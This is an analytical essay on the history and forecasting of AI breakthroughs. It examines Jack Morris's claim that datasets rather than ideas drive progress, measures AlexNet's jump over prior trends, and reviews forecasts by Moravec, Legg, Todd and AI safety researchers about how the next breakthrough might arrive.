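Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* reprints a 2025 essay by the researcher Jack Morris, who argues more strongly than most that AI breakthroughs reuse old components. Morris counts four breakthroughs: deep networks, transformers, learning from human ratings, and reasoning. He writes that their underlying mechanisms arguably all existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough came when researchers could learn from a new source of data. He suggests that without the transformer, they might have learned as much from the web with LSTMs or something else. He expects the next breakthrough to come from new data too, perhaps video or robots.

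Morris mistakenly writes that, to his knowledge, InstructGPT introduced the ratings method in 2022. Ouyang's team, which developed InstructGPT, traces the method to the 2017 paper by Christiano's team. The earlier date supports Morris's view that the methods are old, but it fits less well with his view that data determined the pace of progress, because people could have rated a computer's output at any time. The obstacle was the amount of human feedback required, and Christiano's team overcame it with a method that needed feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

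The other sources of data have similar histories:

| Source of data | Available since | What made it usable |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | GPUs and ways to limit overfitting |
| Web text | 1990s | Transformers and far more computing |
| Human ratings | Always | Reward models |
| Automatic checkers | Decades before o1 | Strong language models |

Only ImageNet was a new dataset in the ordinary sense. In the other three cases the source already existed, and a better method or component let researchers use it. "New data" therefore describes what the combination achieved but doesn't explain why it came when it did. The essay also says little about computing power, although *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed 60–95% of the gains in language models to computing and data together.

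Morris's argument is better supported for the years after 2019. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained the combinations from scratch. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. But the networks were tiny by current standards, and the test consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions. Every design was also a transformer, so the experiment can't show how much the transformer itself contributed. The researchers also argue that the main value of new designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which a small-scale comparison would miss.

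Gundlach's team estimated that LSTMs need far more computing than transformers and that the gap grows with scale, so Morris's alternative history for the transformer looks computationally demanding. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that, at the largest training budgets the team considered for 2025, 91% of all efficiency gains came from the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing computing between bigger networks and more text.

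### Cases that resist the pattern

That rule is hard to describe as either a combination of old parts or a new source of data. Researchers at DeepMind published it in 2022 after training hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that most large models of the time had too many weights for the amount of text they were trained on. The finding was a measurement, and using it didn't require inventing or combining anything. It could have come earlier if someone had funded the experiments.

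Attention is the clearest case where a new idea produced most of an improvement. Adding it to a translation network in 2014 raised the score by half, and Graves's more limited version for handwriting was only a year older. The LSTM of 1997 is similar, since its memory unit was a new component that solved a known problem. Both became parts of later systems. A history that starts with the famous breakthroughs will tend to miss such ideas because they count as old by the time a breakthrough uses them.

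*The Second Half*, an essay on the success of reinforcement learning, disagrees with Morris and lists search, deep reinforcement learning, scaling and reasoning as fundamental innovations. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new idea. Reasoning models contain hardly any new mechanisms, but they do contain an important new idea if the term includes the discovery that a known mechanism works on a good enough language model. Even *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which draws on experience in the field and largely agrees with Morris, makes an exception for reinforcement learning on checked answers, calling it the main algorithmic advance of recent years.

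## Did anyone predict the breakthrough, and how large was the jump?

Before 2012, some people predicted when computers would be powerful enough to match human abilities such as sight, and others were confident that neural networks would eventually succeed. Few people held both views, and most computer vision researchers held neither.

### What vision researchers expected

The journalist who writes Understanding AI took an artificial intelligence course at Princeton in autumn 2008. Neural networks came up in a lecture near the end of the semester, and both the lecture and the textbook gave him the impression that they had become a backwater. Li's group was creating ImageNet in the same building, a project many people also doubted. Li has since said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

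These are memories, and hindsight may have sharpened them. How researchers spent their time is better evidence. Stan Birchfield, who works at Nvidia and teaches computer vision at the University of Washington, took 12 years to write a textbook on image analysis that came out in 2018, so he must have started around 2006. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) writes that he had hoped the textbook would last, but that it was already somewhat out of date on publication because deep learning had eclipsed nearly all of the older methods.

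The best records from the time are the contest results, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) lists team by team. The winner's top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and the number of teams fell from 11 to four. Nobody entered a deep network in either year. Lack of hardware can't be the whole reason, since a University of Amsterdam team used a GPU in 2011 to train a support vector machine.

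Individual teams improved faster than the winning scores did. Xerox's European laboratory cut its error rate from 33.6% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. Tokyo's fell from 44.6% to 36.0% over the same period, then to 26.2% in 2012. But these teams were catching up with the leaders, and the four best entries without a neural network in 2012 all had error rates between 26.2% and 29.6%. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short post that plots such results, describes this as a ceiling on the traditional techniques. The ceiling would have been hard to see in early 2012, when there were only two years of results.

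### Forecasts from computer speed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better computers. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much computing a brain is worth by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which gives

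1 million × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS. He checked this against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that a great player uses his brain for chess with about that efficiency.

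Moravec based his date on the growth of computing power. In 1998 a single AI program typically had about 500 MIPS to work with, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 doublings. Computing power had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and was doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. It would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2024 at the slower rate, or 2016 at the faster one. Moravec allowed for some delay and predicted that home computers would have this much power before 2030.

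He also had an explanation for AI's poor record up to then. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but budgets shrank and research groups multiplied, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

Moravec's trend fits AlexNet's hardware well. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards did about a trillion operations a second, which is 1 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. A researcher's computer that started at 500 MIPS in 1998 and doubled in speed every year would reach that speed in 2009, three years before AlexNet. The comparison is loose, because graphics cards are this fast only at certain kinds of work.

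Moravec was less specific about methods, though what he wrote has held up. He expected learning of all sorts to matter more as computers became more powerful. His example was programs for reading printed text. When computers reached 10 MIPS, these programs relied on hand-designed feature detectors. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He also expected training to happen on large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots that would receive copies of the result. But he didn't say which kind of learning would prove most successful or single out neural networks.

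Moravec's graph of computing power per dollar curved upwards even on a scale where steady exponential growth is a straight line. The inventor Ray Kurzweil likewise claimed that the growth was double exponential, meaning that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had been sceptical, but at the end of 2009 he reported in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that his own data gave the claim some support, though he doubted the trend would hold much longer.

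Legg's forecast was for AI at roughly human level. He thought 2025 the most likely year and gave a 90% probability to the period from 2018 to 2036. His average was 2028, later than the most likely year because he left a fair chance that it would take until the 2030s. He also expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. (Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post that passed the forecast on, turned this into a prediction that such computers would be commonplace.)

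Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years "deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation models, slow feature analysis etc." would lead to something that could do the job of the brain's cortex. Deep belief networks were the kind Hinton trained with his 2006 pre-training method. Legg had read that graphics cards made training them about 100 times faster, and he noted that a PC with two high-end cards could do about 10 trillion operations a second.

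Legg's forecast comes closer to AlexNet than any of the others. Three years before AlexNet, he was thinking about deep networks and a PC with two graphics cards. But he also had three other candidates, and he expected models that learn to reproduce the patterns in their input. He didn't mention convolutional networks or large sets of labelled photographs.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that Legg needed a good reason to be 90% sure of an 18-year window if people who knew as much as he did disagreed. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as one expert who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AI, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted his sample was probably biased.

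At the end of 2011, nine months before AlexNet's win, Legg left the forecast unchanged and added that he expected a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language within eight years, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. He has hardly changed his long-range date since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now gives that date for an AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

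### Confidence in the method

Forecasts based on computer speed predict roughly when machines will be able to do something, regardless of the method, so they would have been just as accurate if support vector machines had won the 2012 contest.

Hinton had backed neural networks since the 1970s, and anyone who backs the same method for that long will look right if it ever succeeds. Sutskever's belief that they would keep improving with more data was a more useful prediction, because it led him to a particular dataset at a particular time. However, Hsu's account of that belief dates from 2025. The closest thing to a record from the time is the paper Sutskever wrote with Krizhevsky and Hinton.

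In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", because larger networks and longer training had helped every time so far. They also thought they had "many orders of magnitude to go" before matching the part of the human visual system that recognises objects. They did not predict when the improvements would come or what error rates to expect.

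"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) suggested that its results could be improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Results did improve, and the contest's winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014. Faster GPUs helped, but so did new designs such as GoogLeNet. Bigger datasets can't explain the gain, because the contest's photographs had stayed the same since 2012.

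One earlier forecast did name both a method and a date. Vapnik bet that nobody would still be using big networks trained with backpropagation by 2005, and he lost.

### How large was the jump?

LeCun was in the audience for Krizhevsky's talk in Florence and afterwards described AlexNet as an "unequivocal turning point" for computer vision, according to Understanding AI. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* tries to put a number on it. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how abruptly technologies improve. It measures a jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress:

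jump = (progress since the last result ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last result

The winning error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, AlexNet's one-year improvement would have taken 3.9 years, so it was about three years ahead of the trend.

The size of the jump depends on the scale used to measure error. In percentage points, a drop from 50% to 49% equals a drop from 2% to 1%, though the second halves the number of mistakes and is surely harder. AI Impacts therefore prefers two other scales. The first is the logarithm of the error rate, which counts every halving equally. The second is the reciprocal, or the number of photographs per mistake, which gives a halving more weight when the error rate is already low.

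| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | −1.826 | −1.955 | −2.608 | 4 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 6 years |

All three are below ten years, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts as substantial. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied the same measure to 38 trends, most of which the group picked because they looked likely to contain jumps. It found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them. For example, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

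The earlier trend is the weak point, since it consists of a single step from 2010 to 2011. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the same arithmetic would give jumps of about 8, 10 and 14 years, and AlexNet would count as a substantial jump on two of the three scales. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump robust only if it clearly departs from an established trend, and two results are hardly enough to establish one.

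The scores are precise. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that AlexNet's error was between 16.0% and 16.8%. But the contest's categories changed in both 2011 and 2012, so the task differed slightly across the three years. Krizhevsky's team also tested AlexNet on the 2010 photographs, where its error was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best method published in 2011. With these figures, the formula gives jumps of about 2.5, 3.5 and 5 years, slightly smaller than AI Impacts' estimates.

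The older methods' best error rate in the contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or one point a year. At that pace, they would have needed about ten more years to match AlexNet's 16.4%, if they could have matched it at all. The data don't show whether AlexNet was three years ahead or ten, but they give no sign of a jump comparable to that of nuclear weapons.

The later winners give a different picture of 2012. The figure for 2015 comes from Birchfield.

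| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Reduction from the previous winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

The gains of 2014 and 2015 were larger than AlexNet's in relative terms, so 2012 looks more like the first year of a faster trend than a single leap. Progress stayed well above its earlier pace after AlexNet's win, though a cautious forecaster might have expected it to slow to that pace again.

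### Recent forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd made much the same mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued.

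| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
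| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most. The last forecast in the table is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

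The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people thought extreme, was among the most accurate, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described.

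Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also chose which forecasts to score, and 18 months of unusually fast progress will make optimistic forecasters look better than a more typical period would.

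One of Todd's errors was about scale. He had not fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who counts in percentage points will see little change in the early years and then be surprised. The choice of scale also changes AI Impacts' estimate from three years to six.

Todd's forecasts are about test scores, revenue and solved problems, and like Moravec's they could come true whatever method the AI used. He came closest to forecasting methods in a March 2025 article, where he argued that four sources of progress would all keep working until 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far, but AI companies were already using them when he wrote. He was therefore predicting, as Krizhevsky's team had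 in 2012, that known methods would keep working.

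## Can the next breakthrough be predicted from parts that already exist?

Todd and Krizhevsky's team forecast that methods already in use would keep working. Predicting a new combination is harder. One approach is to list the parts it needs, work out when the last of them will be ready, and add some time for somebody to join them:

date of breakthrough = date of the limiting component + lag

AlexNet's limiting component was ImageNet, released in 2009, and AlexNet followed three years later, in 2012. The transformer's limiting component was layer normalisation, published in July 2016, and the transformer followed 11 months later, in June 2017.

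These sums come out right because we chose the lags to fit. The formula is more useful for estimating what different dates would have changed. Finishing a part earlier helps only while it is the last one missing. If LeCun had built his digit reader in 1999 instead of 1989, ImageNet would still have been the last part, and AlexNet could still have appeared in 2012. If Li's group had finished ImageNet in 2007, AlexNet might have come two years earlier. Finishing ImageNet in 2000 would not have brought AlexNet forward any further, because Nvidia didn't release CUDA until 2007.

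Someone who knew every component and its date could still be years off in predicting a breakthrough, because the lag after the last component is hard to forecast. For reasoning models, the lag was either about a month or more than four years, depending on which language model one starts from. Even in hindsight, it can be unclear which component was the limiting one. "Attention Is All You Need" reported no test of a transformer without layer normalisation. If the transformer could have worked without it, the last component was residual connections, from December 2015, and the lag was 18 months.

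### A million combinations

The formula also requires a list of the parts the breakthrough will use, which no forecaster has. In 2011, a sensible list for image recognition would have included learning from unlabelled images, which several strong groups favoured but AlexNet did not use.

Suppose a forecaster has narrowed the field to 20 candidate parts. Each one is either in the combination or out of it, so the number of possible combinations is

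2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Knowing that the answer uses exactly five parts would cut the million combinations to 15,504. Krizhevsky's computer could complete about 65 full training runs a year, so trying each five-part combination once would have taken about 240 years. Trying all million would have taken about 16,000 years, without any tuning.

This exaggerates the difficulty, because most combinations make no sense. Parts do different jobs, and a network needs only one part for each job, such as one training rule. With four jobs and five candidates for each, only 5⁴ = 625 combinations remain, which ten computers could try in a year. Sutskever's belief in more data narrowed the choice in a similar way.

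But a list of jobs can be wrong too. In 2016 nearly everyone who designed translation networks would have put a recurrent unit on the list and argued about which kind to use. The transformer has no recurrent unit, so a search through every published one would have missed the design.

### Is the dataset usually the last part?

A forecaster who can't predict which parts will be combined might still know what kind of part to watch for. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross (2016) argues that it is often the dataset. He gives the ages of the main algorithm and dataset behind each of six famous advances.

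| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Web and news text | 0 |
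| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, many from Wikipedia | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human performance on ImageNet, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A set of over 50 Atari games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The algorithms were on average 6.8 times as old as the datasets, though Wissner-Gross, working from rounded averages, gives a ratio of about six. He concludes that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often already exist in the literature, and that prioritizing new datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

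The table is weaker evidence than it looks. It contains only successes, so it can't show how often a good new dataset leads to nothing. ImageNet looked like a failure after its first two contests. The table also has no column for hardware. AlexNet came 23 years after the convolutional network, three years after ImageNet and about five years after CUDA, which suggests that computing power was nearly as scarce as data. Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chess chips and won mostly by searching through positions. The grandmaster games mainly helped with its openings, so calling them the key component is a judgement made in hindsight.

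Wissner-Gross also dates algorithms and datasets differently. He dates each algorithm from its first publication, even though the winning system used a later variant. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because they were last updated in 2010, but Wikipedia opened in 2001. Dating them from 2001 raises the datasets' average age to 4.2 years. Dating GoogLeNet's network from its latest version, as Wissner-Gross does with Watson's documents, makes its age zero and lowers the algorithms' average to 14 years. Together, these changes halve the ratio from 6.8 to 3.4.

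His essay included a forecast, which is a better test. He suggested that the algorithms and hardware needed to pass standardised exams might already exist in 2016, with only the right data missing. Language models now pass such exams, but he was wrong about which part was missing. The transformer appeared a year after he wrote, whereas the web text it learned from already existed.

More recent measurements suggest that progress has come more from data than from design. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, better public text collections made small language models 1.51 times as efficient to train each year from 2019 to 2025, while better designs contributed a factor of 1.24. Most of those collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, and some of the best were made by training a program to pick out useful pages, so the improvement in data was partly an improvement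 in method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer because it also covers better data.

### Following the computing

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued instead in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that programs built on researchers' own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision always lost in the long run to general methods that could use more computing. On this view, a forecaster should watch the price of computing and favor methods that improve with more of it.

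AlexNet fits this advice well, since it beat programs that relied on hand-designed descriptions of images. The advice is less useful for choosing between two methods that both learn. LSTMs and transformers both improve with more computing, as did the networks that learned from unlabelled images. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023, counting every doubling equally, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They describe progress as long periods of refinement punctuated by rare changes of design. Nobody could have predicted the timing of that switch from the price of computing.

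Past rates of improvement can also be a poor guide to future progress. Suppose a company has used the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer for years and only made it bigger. Its method appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that measure it never improves. Someone who extrapolates the 63% figure will expect a stream of new ideas when there was only one. Forethought treats such cases as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from the past.

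Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, draws nearly the opposite lesson from AlexNet. The experts' settled view in 2011 was wrong, and Lee warns against letting today's view, that bigger networks and more data bring progress, "harden into dogma". In 2024 he wrote that there was at least a chance that progress from scaling would stall within a few years, which hasn't happened so far. His warning is sound but hard to act on, because many people ignored the conventional wisdom in 2011 and most of them were not close to a breakthrough like AlexNet.

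### A surprise from a small laboratory

The 2012 breakthrough came out of a student's bedroom, so the next one may also come from somewhere obscure. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further than most in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), arguing that language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence, which somebody will eventually find. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of some 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. Nobody knows how the brain works, but its design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and people invented farming and rockets without any change to it.

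Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could train such an AI to human level from scratch. He also expects very little warning, because few people will pay attention to the method until it does something language models can't. From that point, he thinks it would take between zero and 30 person-years, and at most about two calendar years, to reach AI far beyond human ability.

He concedes that the breakthroughs behind profitable technologies rarely come years later than they could have. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

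AlexNet only partly fits this picture. Krizhevsky needed little hardware and about a year, but he also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs from Li's much larger project. Other groups had already won smaller contests with similar networks, so close observers had some warning. Many people then worked for three more years to bring the winning error in the ImageNet contest down from 16.4% to 3.6%.

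Sutskever makes a milder version of the argument. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said research was now coming back. He pointed out that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's. After his remarks spread, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

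Patel raised a good objection. The transformer won people over only gradually, as they tried it with more computing power, so how would a laboratory with 50 ideas know which one is the next transformer? Sutskever replied that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion and could afford to find out. Patel put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5–6 billion a year. Sutskever has a stake in the answer, since his company depends on small teams being able to compete. He is right that both designs were cheap to discover, but establishing how much the transformer mattered was expensive.

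### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, expects gradual change. He reasons that a slightly worse version of anything is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he makes this testable by predicting that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

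Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, disputes that systems built from similar parts will perform similarly. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he gives the example of AlphaGo, which contained few new parts but still broke the trend in computer Go. He argues that a program with 19 of 20 necessary insights won't necessarily have 95% of the ability.

Whether the next breakthrough can be predicted from existing parts depends on how the parts combine. If each of 20 parts adds a twentieth of the performance, a system with 19 of them is 95% as good, but if their contributions multiply, one factor near zero brings the performance of the whole system close to zero. AlexNet has parts of both kinds. Its normalisation step lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, while the network would have learned nothing without backpropagation or some substitute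 for it.

AlexNet had several weaker predecessors in handwriting, traffic sign and speech recognition. Someone who followed only the ImageNet contest would have missed them, because nobody had entered a deep network there before. Christiano's argument holds up better than Yudkowsky's here, but it helps only a forecaster who knows which smaller tasks to watch.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputed Byrnes's scenario in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that an early, inefficient version of the new method would come first, and that companies would run it on huge computers and probably combine it with language models. He expects somebody to have automated large parts of AI research on a much bigger machine more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming GPU.

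Greenblatt uses Go to estimate the pace, and thinks a program like AlphaGo Zero needs 30 to 300 times more computing to improve from skilled play to far beyond the best human. Gundlach and colleagues cite figures that put the growth in computing used to train notable models at about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase takes about two and a half years and a 300-fold increase about four. A company that already owned the computers could move much faster.

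Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, each of the brain's tricks must have been useful when it appeared, so researchers should also see benefits along the way. A third replied with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines that all worked, but someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position. The logic seems right to me. Even if something developed gradually, people won't necessarily rediscover it gradually.

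### AI systems that search for combinations

AI systems now do part of AI research, which makes combinations much easier to try. Faster hardware alone has already shortened each trial. LeCun's 1989 network took three days to train, and Karpathy (2022) retrained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. At that speed, one laptop could test all 15,504 five-part combinations of 20 parts in 16 days, and all of the roughly one million combinations of any size in three years. AI agents could write the programs.

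However, such a search would probably have rejected the transformer, because tests on small networks favour whatever works at that size. When Karpathy built a transformer about as small as LeCun's network, it could not match the older design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar problem with the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Small models trained on it did much worse than models trained on an older, smaller collection, although the researchers expect the Pile to give better results at larger scales.

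A more careful search would train each candidate at several sizes and compare how fast the candidates improve. Gundlach's team could see the transformer's steeper curve in networks of under 30 million weights, though this took 88 runs per design.

Even curve fitting can give the wrong answer. In 2020, researchers used it to work out a rule for dividing computing between bigger networks and more text. The rule was mistaken, and DeepMind replaced it in 2022 using the same kind of curve fitting. Gundlach and colleagues report that later studies traced the mistake partly to the small size of the networks. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests that the correction took so long because the error hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many very large runs. An AI agent would have needed those runs too.

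The automated search that produced EfficientNet in 2019 chose among building blocks that people had picked in advance. ASI-Arch, a system that a team in Shanghai described in July 2025, used AI agents to propose, program and test new designs. After 1,773 experiments, the team reported 106 successful designs. All were forms of linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, and they relied heavily on familiar components such as gates and small convolutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses language models to rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It found a better way to split up a large multiplication, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

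These systems mostly recombined or tuned known parts. None of the three removed a part that most researchers thought necessary, the way "Attention Is All You Need" removed recurrence. They are also early examples, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Automated research may be especially well suited to finding better text collections. In remarks reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Greenblatt says many past improvements look like something an automated researcher could find by testing one collection after another. A shortage of new data might then limit progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) doubts that such shortages will stop AI-driven progress from accelerating, though it expects them to slow that progress.

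In 2025, Byrnes wrote that he did not expect language models to discover the next kind of AI themselves. He classed them with search engines and programming libraries as useful tools for human researchers. Since then, as Todd notes in a comparison of forecasts, AI has solved a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. This makes it harder to believe that AI systems will contribute only as tools.

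AI agents that do research should shorten the lag between the arrival of the last component and the breakthrough more reliably than they make that component arrive sooner. An agent that has read the literature doesn't need someone like Sutskever to persuade it to try an unfashionable method, and it can write the GPU code in an afternoon. It would still have had to wait for ImageNet, unless it could also have organised the labelling.

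### What a forecaster can hope to get right

Costs are among the easier things to predict. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy's nanochat now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown of the saving:

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

The factors are cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, code better fitted to the hardware, and better data. The size of each factor is a guess, but the total is not, and it means that the cost halved about every nine months. Someone could have extrapolated this trend without knowing any of the factors.

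The rate is uncertain, though. Epoch AI's central estimate is that language models become three times as efficient each year, with a lower bound of 1.5 times. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 243-fold and about eightfold.

Broad descriptions of future systems can also hold up. After rerunning the 1989 network in 2022, Karpathy predicted that neural networks in 2055 would be basically the same, only about ten million times larger, and that a personal computer would by then train the best models of 2022 in about a minute. The first prediction is likely to be right because it is so general. It would have been correct in 1989 too, but nobody could have learned about attention or ImageNet from it. He also imagined people in 2055 getting an enormous network to do things by asking it in English, but ChatGPT, which people use in this way, came out later in 2022.

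Missing parts are easier to identify than the combination that will use them, because people can see what existing systems fail at. Sutskever thinks today's models generalise far worse than people, who learn to drive in about ten hours. He expects one remedy to be a value function, a network that judges whether a half-finished attempt is going well. This forecast is more useful than most because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. DeepSeek's team tried to train a value function for reasoning and failed, but Sutskever called pessimism about this approach a lack of faith in deep learning.

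Li's case shows that a researcher can identify a missing part without predicting which method will use it. She was right that image recognition lacked a large and varied collection of examples, but she did not foresee that the method would be a neural network.
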